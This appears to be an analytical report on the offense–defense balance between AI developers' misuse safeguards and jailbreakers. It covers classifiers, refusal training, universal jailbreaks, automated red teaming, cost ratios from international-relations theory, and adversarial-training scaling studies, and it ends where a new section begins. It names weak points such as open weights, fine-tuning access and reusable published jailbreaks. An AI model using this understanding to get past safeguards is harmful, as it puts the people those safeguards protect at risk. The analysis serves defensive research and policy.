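# Is the offense–defense balance in AI model safeguards shifting toward attackers?

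## How AI models are guarded against misuse, and how the guards fail

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks in response to ordinary written requests. The knowledge that lets a model help a pharmacologist or a network administrator could also help someone make a poison or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some people try to get past these safeguards for fun, others because the developer pays them to find weaknesses, and a few because they want the harmful help.

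Most safeguards depend on where the model runs. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use hosted models, which run on machines the company controls. This lets the company inspect every incoming request and outgoing answer. Much of the public detail about how these defences work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in presenting them well.

### The path of one request

A user who asks a hosted model how to make a respiratory virus grow better in the laboratory might be a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, and the wording of the question alone doesn't show which.

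Developers can start by setting different limits for different accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September 2026, describes stricter refusals for accounts that the company rates as higher risk, and looser limits for life-science organisations that have passed a check of their identity and purpose. Such vetting takes staff time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes manually reviewing each applicant's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. A genuine researcher who has not applied faces the same limits as any other unvetted user.

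The request then reaches a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens requests, answers or the model's internal signals and blocks harmful ones. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one decides only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or computer security. If it does, a slower one determines where the content falls on a list of risks and blocks anything too high on it. This arrangement saves money, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed with a similar design at Anthropic. The smaller classifier read all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to one roughly three times its size. Because the smaller classifier never blocks anything, its false alarms use a little extra computing but don't deny any customer an answer. It still accounted for about 77 percent of the system's cost because it read everything.

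If the request gets through, the model itself may decline it, because refusal training teaches it to turn down harmful requests. OpenAI also trained Astra on attacks written by other AI models. Refusal training doesn't require another system to run alongside the model, but it does require more training beforehand and makes the model less useful afterwards. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 for safe answers to the most severe prompts, up from its predecessor's 0.943, but its score for not refusing harmless prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

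If the model starts to answer, another classifier checks the text as it appears. In some higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors the numerical activity inside the model. If that activity resembles the run-up to a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to continue. Monitoring this activity takes little extra compute because the model has already produced it. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's early classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. A later version, which judged each answer together with its question, used about 50 percent more compute than its predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues then cut that version's compute by a factor of more than 40, and much of the reduction came from using signals from inside the model.

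False positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, can now be a far greater burden than computing, and developers accept many of them on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably innocent but that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones slip by. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company made this margin much wider than before. Blocked requests went to a weaker model instead, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The burden was very uneven, though. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Two months later, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent,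 though those on virology and toxicology still went there.

By contrast, the system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two figures count different things, but most of the gap probably comes from the range of topics each set of classifiers had to cover. Developers can also cut false positives by changing what they prohibit. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in computer security, partly because the company had decided to let the new model search for software flaws.

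Developers can also review logs after a model has answered or refused a request. Classifiers used at this stage can be larger and slower because no user is waiting, and they can detect patterns across weeks of requests that look innocent individually. Storing the logs reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for all traffic on its strongest models, including traffic from business customers. It later announced a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Until that system was ready, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which left little or nothing from them to review later.

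An account that triggers enough alerts gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then tighten the account's limits, suspend it or ban it. The company calls this a coarse tool because a diligent security researcher's activity can look much like a criminal's.

Safeguards also depend on the people who maintain them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards, and it has since been setting up round-the-clock monitoring of reported failures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a similar 24-hour response programme and warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic estimates that it can often fix a flaw within one to ten days by adjusting a classifier, but that a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months.

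Engineers layer several safeguards so that one failure is not enough for an attacker to succeed, an approach they call defence in depth. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated. But an input that confuses the model may also confuse a classifier built from a similar model. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same request.

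### Jailbreaks

Safeguards sometimes fail by accident and sometimes because of a jailbreak, an input or procedure designed to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin; narrow ones, which unlock some specific harmful behaviour; and universal ones. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic rated the jailbreak as minor because weaker models on the market could also find the software flaws that the jailbroken model found.

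A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares it to a recipe, and his *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) contrasts it with social media screenshots in which someone has got a model to produce one offensive sentence. However, sources set different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, yet their headline result is that no attack drew answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack that succeeded on six of the eight would meet their definition without contradicting that result. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 used another test, whether the user can deal with the model as if it had no safeguards. A developer's statement that nobody has found a universal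 jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which definition the developer used.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because harmful projects usually require many answers. Anthropic expects that a person without expert training who wanted to build a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, as laboratory attempts failed and raised new questions. OpenAI reasons similarly and says it is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer. A person who needed a new jailbreak for every question would spend most of the project jailbreaking, and each attempt would give the developer another chance to notice. In one public challenge that Anthropic ran, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four answered all eight. The last question took each of those four at least three more hours, which suggests that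 even they could not simply reuse their method.

This argument assumes that an attacker needs more than one short session of help, and Anthropic admits some doubt about that. A person might get a good plan in one session and carry it out alone. Anthropic left such cases out of its main analysis and concedes that its protection against them is weaker. The assumption seems even more doubtful in computer security, where a single answer can be very valuable. Under Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, a narrow and unreliable jailbreak can still receive a high grade if it yields one previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

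People used to find jailbreaks through patient work. In automated jailbreaking, software or another AI model does the search with little human effort. Developers use it on their own products as part of red teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. OpenAI has built an attacking model called GPT-Red for this purpose. One portion of its automated search against Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI's testers could also read Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal rules. Outsiders cannot, so they would probably have to search longer for the same result.

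### Who attacks, and through what kind of access

A jailbreak that one person can't manage may take another only an afternoon. Anthropic's severity scale distinguishes two skills that affect this, knowledge of the harmful subject, such as virology or hacking, and skill at manipulating AI models. A good virologist may have no idea how to jailbreak a model, while someone who jailbreaks models well may be unable to tell whether the virology in their answers is correct.

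A novice has little of either and depends on what others have published. Anthropic considers the most important case to be a publicly available universal jailbreak that people with harmful aims then pick up. Novices also stand to gain the most uplift, meaning what a model adds to what a person could do with other tools. A skilled individual can develop a jailbreak alone, given enough time. Hired testers provide the closest measure of what such a person can do, but they overstate it, since the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts.

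A funded group, whether a criminal business or a state weapons programme, can afford the most expensive attacks. It can employ both kinds of specialist, pay for automated searches and keep going after losing a few accounts. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A funded group may need a model's basic guidance less than other attackers do, because it already has scientists, but a very capable model could still speed up their work.

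How an attacker reaches the model matters as much as the attacker's skill. An attacker using a hosted chat window faces every layer described above. Businesses more often use a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Thousands of people may use the model through one customer's account, so OpenAI lets customers attach an identifier to each end user. Without identifiers, a ban can affect everyone on the account. Some interfaces also offer fine-tuning, in which the customer trains the model further on examples it chooses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that this kind of access can create weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

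Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run the model on private hardware. The developer can't check or suspend these users' accounts, read their logs, or fix vulnerabilities in copies already downloaded. The only remaining safeguard is the model's own training, and the institute notes that people can cheaply remove its refusals.

### What an attack success rate measures

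Researchers usually measure how well attacks work against safeguards by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If a tester sends 100 harmful requests using some jailbreak and gets 20 harmful answers, the rate is 20 percent. The rate also depends on how many tries each request gets.

A jailbreak's measured success rate rises with the number of tries it is allowed, even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first had 392 tries at each request, while the second's score was based on a single final answer. If each try had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries would be 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

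The rate also doesn't measure how much time or money an attack takes. For a program that can send hundreds of requests unnoticed, 392 tries may be trivial. If the developer suspends the account after the tenth try, the attacker has just under a 10 percent chance of success before needing a new account. The rate also leaves out the work done before the test. A jailbreak that works every time may have taken an hour or three months to find. OpenAI partly addresses this by plotting how often attacks on Astra fail as the number of allowed attempts grows, but the chart doesn't show the attacker's hours or money, or the developer's own spending.

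The offense–defense balance compares what an attacker needs to get useful help with causing harm from a model against what the developer must give up to prevent it. The balance shifts toward attackers when successful attacks become easier relative to defence, and this can vary by attacker and by model. A developer could get better at stopping novices in its own chat window in the same year that a funded group gets what it wants from another company's downloaded weights.

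## The offense–defense balance in international relations, and how to apply it to safeguards

Political scientists use the offense–defense balance to explain why states that want only to be safe sometimes end up in arms races and wars. An army that protects a country can usually also invade its neighbours, so the neighbours feel less safe and arm themselves, a problem known as the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call his article foundational in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Jervis wrote about conquest, but later writers have applied the idea to cyberattacks and other contests that don't involve capturing land.

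### What a dollar of defence buys

Jervis wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He expressed this in terms of money by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack.

The offense–defense balance affects how an arms race develops. Suppose a country adds $100 million of attacking forces and its neighbour can offset them with $50 million of fortifications. If the first country responds at all, it also spends a smaller sum, and spending soon levels off. If the neighbour had needed $200 million instead, each round of spending could be larger than the last.

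Jervis was asking for a marginal exchange rate, which is how much more one side must spend to cancel a given increase in the other side's spending. The idea applies fairly easily to safeguards. Suppose a developer spends an extra $1 million on classifiers, and a jailbreak that used to take a skilled attacker one day now takes seven. The exchange rate compares the $1 million with the cost of the attacker's six extra days.

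Jervis also asked whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait. Garfinkel and Dafoe, following other scholars, treat first-strike advantage as separate from the offense–defense balance. It has little bearing on safeguards, because a developer can't attack the people who might attack its model. A developer that searches for jailbreaks before attackers do is still defending.

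### Attack that is easier than usual

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, defined the balance more broadly, as the relative ease of aggression and of defence against it. He counted anything that affects that ease, not only weapons. In the First World War, defenders could send reinforcements to a threatened point by rail faster than invaders could, because the invaders couldn't use the defenders' lines. Mountains and oceans help defenders, as do alliances that bring other armies to their side. Popular governments can also arm their citizens for guerrilla resistance, which unpopular governments couldn't do without risking a revolution.

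Some of these causes have counterparts in AI. The closest to geography is where the model runs. Requests to a hosted model must pass through the company's machines, where the company can place defences, much as an invading army must cross a strait. An open-weight model lacks this barrier because attackers can run it on their own machines. Developers that warn one another about new jailbreaks behave somewhat like a defensive alliance, since each benefits from the others' monitoring. The popularity of governments has no obvious counterpart.

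Van Evera suggested two measures of the offense–defense balance. The first is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. This fits safeguards poorly, because few attackers have resources comparable to those of a leading AI company. The second is how large a resource advantage an attacker needs for a given chance of success. This fits better, because we can ask what resources an attacker needs for an even chance of getting a model's help with a harmful project, whether or not the attacker's budget is comparable to the developer's.

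Van Evera thought it was almost never easier to conquer than to defend, so he used "offense dominant" to mean only that attack was easier than usual. A period could be offense dominant even if attackers still needed more resources than defenders. With safeguards, attackers probably need fewer resources than defenders in most cases. A developer may spend millions of dollars guarding a model that someone can jailbreak for thousands. Calling such a model "defense dominant" in Van Evera's sense would mean only that attacks on it had become unusually hard, but readers could easily think it meant that attacks now cost more than the defenses.

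### The cost ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replaced the loose idea of ease of attack with a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has spent $1 billion on defending its border and an invader would need to spend $3 billion to get across, the ratio is 3:1. A smaller ratio means an easier attack. They were responding to critics who complained that offense–defense theory had no agreed definition of its main variable and that nobody could measure it. People now make the same complaint about AI safeguards.

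For safeguards, the cost ratio is what an attacker must spend to succeed divided by what the defender has spent. The attacker's costs include working time, compute, accounts lost to bans and any payments to specialists. The defender's costs include refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and the staff who maintain them. The harmful help that the attacker wants from the model takes the place of territory.

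Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use their forces optimally. Otherwise, the ratio would partly measure mistakes. A general who loses an army through bad planning has not shown that the border was strong. Similarly, a tester's three months of work on a jailbreak does not show that the model is well guarded if a better tester would have found it in an afternoon. The cost of any known successful attack is therefore an upper limit on the attacker's cost in the ratio, since a cheaper attack may exist that nobody has found. The assumption applies to defenders too. A developer that spends $10 million but leaves an obvious flaw open for a year will have a very low cost ratio because of its own negligence.

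One also has to decide what counts as success. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the older definitions treat victory as all or nothing and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. Neither is true of a jailbreak. They therefore start from a more general relation, which economists call a contest success function. Write A for the attacker's investment, D for the defender's, and F(A, D) for the success the attacker can expect. Pick a level of success, S*. The cost ratio is then

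(the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*) ÷ D.

Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the fraction, putting the defender's investment in the numerator, so a larger number means an easier attack. Both versions measure the same thing.

The choice of S* can change the result a great deal. In Anthropic's public challenge, far more people got past the classifiers on one question than on all eight, so the cost ratio for the same system and attackers would be far lower with S* set at one answer than at eight. Two people who disagree about whether a model is well defended may have different values of S* in mind.

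Writing the ratio this way also shows that it can change as D grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that an earlier definition by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones implicitly assumes a constant ratio. In his example, an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million. If the balance is simply 3:1, the attacker must also need $6 million against $2 million, and $300 million against $100 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by tying the ratio to what the defender has deployed, though they give the point little emphasis.

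### When the advantage changes direction

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker goes around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. If both sides double their spending, the defender may therefore gain even though neither has outspent the other.

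They work through a similar case in computer security, where an attacker and a defender both search a piece of software for flaws. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. Suppose the software has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D, with neither exceeding N, the attacker finds A flaws, of which the defender has on average missed the fraction (N − D)/N. The expected number of usable flaws is then A × (N − D)/N.

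The results for software with ten flaws are easy to calculate:

| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort needed to expect one usable flaw | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible | none |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides search different parts of the software and the attacker finds flaws the defender has missed. Past the halfway point, the defender has found most of the flaws, and few remain for the attacker. The cost ratio falls from 1.11 to 0.40 and then climbs back. Someone who saw only the first half would conclude that defence was not worthwhile.

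Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where attackers gain at low levels of investment and defenders gain at high ones. They worked out that this happens when a fully defended point is safe and the defender can fully defend every point by spending enough. Until the defender has done so, the attacker must also be able to find gaps and gain something from exploiting them.

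Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. More spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker, and there is no apparent point at which it would start to help the defender. A solid wall of interceptors would protect the ship, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that such a wall is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

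Guarding an AI model is more like repairing software than shooting down missiles if a developer can eventually cover every attack. A language model accepts practically any text, so nobody can list every possible jailbreak and fix each one. But many jailbreaks may exploit a small number of underlying weaknesses, and a developer that repaired those would block many attacks at once. If instead each jailbreak is more or less its own problem, and some fraction always gets past the filters, missile defence is the better comparison. Experiments on how attacks and defences respond to more computing can help settle which comparison fits.

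The one sure way to cover everything is to block the whole subject. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Like the wall of interceptors, such broad blocking starts to harm the people it is meant to protect. Every added layer turns away more students, doctors and vaccine researchers, and at some point the developer stops adding layers because of them, even if it has money for more.

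The value of fixing flaws also depends on whether attackers would have found them. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that repairing a flaw found by a defender achieves little, because an attacker would probably not have found it. The best evidence Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported Rescorla, though not conclusively. They add that attackers and defenders might find more of the same flaws if both used highly optimised search tools, which would favour defenders. The same may hold for automated jailbreaking. If OpenAI's GPT-Red tends to find the jailbreaks that outsiders' programs would have found, fixing them removes jailbreaks that attackers would have used.

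The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. But AI developers release new models every few months, and each may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. A developer that keeps replacing its model could spend years approaching full coverage without reaching it.

### Spending more, or getting more for the money

Scholars disagree about whether a change that comes purely from spending should count as a shift in the balance. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, define the balance as everything apart from arms levels that raises an attacker's chance of success relative to the defender's. On that definition, a state shifts the balance if it invents a better siege gun, but not if it doubles its army. Garfinkel and Dafoe use measures that change in both cases, although they too distinguish technology that alters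 what a given investment achieves from technology that only increases the amount invested.

Both kinds of change happen to safeguards. Anthropic's researchers made their classifiers far cheaper to run, so each dollar bought more defence. The company also moved more staff onto safeguards before a launch, which bought more defence at roughly the old price. Attackers can improve in both ways too, by finding a better method or by running an old one on cheaper computers.

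The cost ratio doesn't separate the effects of spending from those of invention, which is a real weakness for prediction. A developer that leads by outspending attackers has to keep outspending them, whereas one that has found a better design may keep some of its lead even if budgets stay flat. Still, the ratio is practical because one can calculate it without first deciding how much of a change came from money and how much from invention.

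### Telling offence from defence

The other variable in Jervis's theory is whether states can tell arms meant for attack from arms meant for defence. Forts can't cross a border, so a country that builds only forts makes itself safer without alarming its neighbours. They also get some warning if it later decides to attack, because it must first acquire tanks or heavy guns. The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and offensive arms look like defensive ones, and safest when neither is true.

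European leaders before 1914 believed they were in the most dangerous situation. They expected a short war that favoured whoever moved first, and they planned accordingly. But trenches and machine guns favoured defenders, and the war was long and enormously deadly. Van Evera concluded from his historical cases that beliefs about the balance have had even larger effects than the balance itself. Beliefs could also affect safeguards, though less dramatically. A developer convinced that jailbreakers always win will spend little on stopping them, so its models will remain easy to attack.

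Most safeguards are purely defensive. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents can't harm other people's computers, and honest users have no reason to defend themselves against it. No security dilemma arises between the developer and its attackers, so the theory's predictions about arms races between states that fear each other don't apply. Automated jailbreaking tools are harder to classify as offensive or defensive, because the same program can find weaknesses for a developer to fix or for a criminal to exploit. A company that publishes such a tool helps both developers and criminals.

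The models themselves are even harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI is mostly neutral between attack and defence. Software that recognises unusual patterns can detect an intrusion or help an intruder avoid detection, and its effect depends on how people develop, deploy and control it.

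For safeguards, Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence applies to requests rather than weapons. Since harmful and innocent requests can look alike, a developer has to choose between letting some attackers through and turning away some honest users. False positives result largely from this difficulty. Jervis's point about warning also applies, but only partly. A string of blocked requests can alert a developer to an attack in preparation, just as a neighbour's new tanks alert a general, but it can also come from innocent work.

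### Where the fit is poor

Offense–defense theory usually deals with two states of known size. An AI developer faces an unknown number of attackers, most of whom it will never identify, and stopping nearly all of them may not be enough. If 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A cost ratio calculated for one attacker doesn't account for this cumulative risk. Corsi and colleagues depart further from the two-state model by treating society as a whole as the party that AI may harm or protect. They think offense often has a natural advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everywhere. That seems right, but attackers had the same advantage against walls and borders, and defenders still often won.

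Unlike a $3 billion invasion force, a jailbreak can also be copied for free. If one person spends $5,000 finding a jailbreak and posts it online, 1,000 others can use it, and the average cost falls to $5 each. The cost of discovery is then a poor measure of what a typical attacker pays. Copying also helps defenders, at least with hosted models, because a developer can repair its classifier once and the repair applies to every user's next request. The damage from a published jailbreak therefore depends heavily on how long it keeps working, which neither side's spending measures. With open-weight models, attackers can still copy jailbreaks for free, but the developer can't apply a repair to every user's copy.

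A developer can spread the cost of a safeguard across all its users because the same classifier screens everyone, whereas soldiers who guard one stretch of border can't guard another at the same time. A $10 million safeguard on a service with 100 million users costs 10 cents per user, and it applies to every attacker. If 10,000 people each had to find their own jailbreak at $5,000, they would spend $50 million in total, five times what the developer spent. Comparing one attacker's spending with the developer's entire budget therefore makes defence look worse than it is. But the budget omits what honest users lose when the system blocks them, which makes defence look cheaper than it is, and I would not expect the two errors to cancel.

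Finally, a jailbreak involves no territory to hold. Van Evera reserved the word "offense" for taking and holding land, and set aside attacks that do neither. A jailbreak is more like a raid. The attacker leaves with answers that the developer can't get back, whereas an army that has lost a province can hope to retake it. But once a hosted model's developer repairs the flaw, the attacker has to start again, with only what the earlier answers taught. The repair may stop someone who has twelve of the fifty answers they need, but it comes too late to stop someone who needed only one.

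Developers also cannot rely much on retaliation. Jervis observed that nuclear weapons had made defence practically impossible but had not made states insecure, because an attacker could expect to be destroyed in return. The worst a developer can do to an attacker on its own is close an account. It can refer a case to the police, but it may not know who the attacker is.

### Level and trend

In an invented example, a developer spends $5 million on safeguards in the first year, and the cheapest successful attack costs $500. In the second year, the developer spends $10 million and the cheapest attack costs $5,000. The ratio of attack cost to safeguard spending goes from 1:10,000 to 1:2,000.

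The balance has shifted toward the defender by a factor of five, but by Jervis's dollar test it still favours the attacker, who needs only one dollar for every $2,000 of defence. The shift is a trend, meaning the direction in which the cost ratio moves over time, while the dollar test measures the level, meaning the ratio at a particular moment. Much of the argument over whether attackers are winning comes from people who infer the level from the trend, or the trend from the level.

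Between the two years, the developer spent an extra $5 million and the attacker needed an extra $4,500 to cancel it. The marginal exchange rate was therefore about $1 of attacker spending for every $1,100 of developer spending. This still heavily favored the attacker, but the overall ratio improved for the developer because its new spending was far more effective per dollar than its earlier spending.

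A third year shows how the numbers can mislead:

| Year | Spending on safeguards | Price of a successful attack | Cost ratio | Exchange rate on the added spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $500 | 1:10,000 | |
| 2 | $10 million | $5,000 | 1:2,000 | about 1:1,100 |
| 3 | $40 million | $10,000 | 1:4,000 | 1:6,000 |

In the third year the attack costs twice as much as in the second, but the developer quadrupled its spending to get there, so the cost ratio moved back toward the attacker. The developer might well announce, truthfully, that its model has never been harder to break. A rising attack price therefore doesn't show that defenders are gaining unless we also know how much they spent to raise it. The answer also depends on which year is the starting point, since the third year is worse for the defender than the second but still better than the first.

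An improving cost ratio may not keep improving. If every further doubling of the budget after the second year had multiplied the price of an attack by ten, the ratio would have improved fivefold each time and reached 1:1 at a budget of roughly $264 million, but the third year did not follow that trend. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models give a more principled reason for caution, because in them the direction of the trend depends on how much the two sides have already invested. The ratio could therefore start to improve after several bad years, or stop improving after several good ones because the developer is unwilling to block more honest requests.

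The trend has a practical advantage over the level because some errors cancel out. Developers rarely publish everything they spend on safeguards. If the true figures for the first two years were double the ones above, the ratios would become 1:20,000 and 1:4,000, but the improvement would still be fivefold. This works only if the figures are off by the same factor in both years. A developer that began counting refusal training as a safeguard cost in the second year would seem to have become less efficient when only its accounting had changed.

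The level also matters, because it helps determine who can get through now. For judging that, the price of an attack is more useful than the ratio, and 1:1 isn't a natural threshold because the developer's spending protects against everyone. At $5,000, a curious student probably gives up. A criminal group with $1 million could pay for 200 such attacks, or 100 at the third year's higher price.

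## The view that attackers are gaining

People who think attackers are gaining cite experiments in which extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders, and AI models that now find jailbreaks with little human help. Some also suspect the best attackers are saving their jailbreaks for more capable models. These arguments come from different authors, and the researchers who ran the computing experiments think defenders could eventually take the lead.

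### When both sides double their computing

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues made the most direct measurement in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024). They varied the attacker's and the defender's compute separately to find out which side would gain if both had more.

They used two families of models that anyone can download, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia comes in ten sizes, all trained on the same text, so the models differ in little except size. After the researchers adapted them, the Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, and the researchers used its models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

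Most of the tasks required a model to sort text into two classes. They included detecting spam, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, judging the helpfulness or harmlessness of chatbot answers, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. An attack on a classifier succeeded if it made the model misclassify text that it had previously classified correctly. The researchers also attacked Qwen2.5 chat models to see whether they would answer harmful questions that they normally refused. But they trained only the classifiers to resist attack, so the comparison between attack and defence is based only on the classifiers.

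They varied how long a program could search for a way to fool the model, and defended the model with adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of attacks on itself. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from that pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent, and more rounds cut it to below 5 percent.

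They then worked out how much computing an attacker needed to succeed 2 percent of the time against spam filters with different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted the results on a chart where each equal step multiplies computing by the same factor. If A is the attacker's computing and D the defender's, a straight line on such a chart means

A = k × D^s,

where s is the slope and k is a constant. With a slope of 1, doubling D doubles A, and the cost ratio A/D stays the same, as Lynn-Jones's definition of the balance assumed. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size they compared. Take an invented slope of 0.5. A defender that doubled its computing would force the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much. A defender that used 100 times as much would raise the attacker's cost tenfold, so the cost ratio would fall to a tenth of what it was. The slopes were even lower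 when the attack differed from the one in the training.

When the slope is between 0 and 1, more training still increases the computing an attack needs, so an attacker with a fixed budget will eventually have to give up. To gain, attackers must use more computing too, but their use can grow more slowly than the defender's. In the example above, an attacker who used just over 10 times as much would outpace a defender that used 100 times as much. Falling computing prices therefore favour attackers, because both sides can buy more for the same money.

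Howe and colleagues think defenders could still gain the advantage as models grow. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to become as robust as smaller ones, although each round used more computing, and attackers needed more computing to break them. In the formula, a larger model has a higher k even if s stays below 1. If these trends continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computing than defending it. Without adversarial training, however, a spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth its size.

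Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested part of this idea using data that Howe and colleagues had released. Using a preregistered method, Canale calculated how much adversarial training each Pythia spam filter needed to keep a fixed attack's success rate at or below 10 percent. The computing needed grew roughly as the 0.6 power of model size (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much computing for its defence. As models grew, the computing needed for defence fell from about 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent of the computing used in their original training.

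This is encouraging for developers of large models, but it doesn't overturn the finding about slopes, because Canale kept the strength of the attack constant. A real attacker might use more computing against a larger and more useful model. The exponent of 0.6 may also be too low, because the smaller models trained for more rounds on a different schedule, which probably increased the computing they used. And none of the models trained only against a weak attack reached the 10 percent target against the strong one.

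That last result bears on whether guarding a model is more like repairing software or shooting down missiles. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) gives a reason to think it is more like missile defence. In its model, attackers can combine skills, and the defender has to spread a limited budget over the possible combinations. Ten skills make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of skills leaves each pair with about a quarter of the protection, which raises the attacker's expected success.

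How much this matters depends on whether protection against one attack also works against others. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training against their strongest attack protected models of every size against a weaker one. The larger models also kept most of their protection when the researchers altered the strong attack slightly, but no model reliably kept it when they altered the attack further. A defender can therefore protect against many attacks at once, but these experiments give no evidence that it can protect against all of them.

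The experiments differ from attacks on today's assistants and the defenses against them. The models are small, and a spam filter gives one of two answers, whereas an assistant can give a harmful answer in countless ways. But developers also guard assistants with classifiers, so the results are more relevant than they may look. The strongest attack needed access to the model's internal numbers, which outsiders have for an open-weight model but not for a hosted one. The attacker also had to repeat the work for each piece of text, while the defender did it once to protect against all attackers.

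The defender also had only one method. Howe and colleagues did not test several safeguards together, and they suggest that a more efficient kind of adversarial training might improve the slope. The slope describes what a defender gains from using more of the same method, so it doesn't capture improvements like the redesign that let Anthropic's researchers run their classifiers with less than a fortieth of the computing. Canale tried out a jailbreak test on newer models but dropped it before registering that part of the study, so the slope for current assistants has not been measured.

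### When a model does the searching

Skilled labour used to be the main bottleneck in finding jailbreaks. If AI models can do this work, attacks could become cheaper even while safeguards improve.
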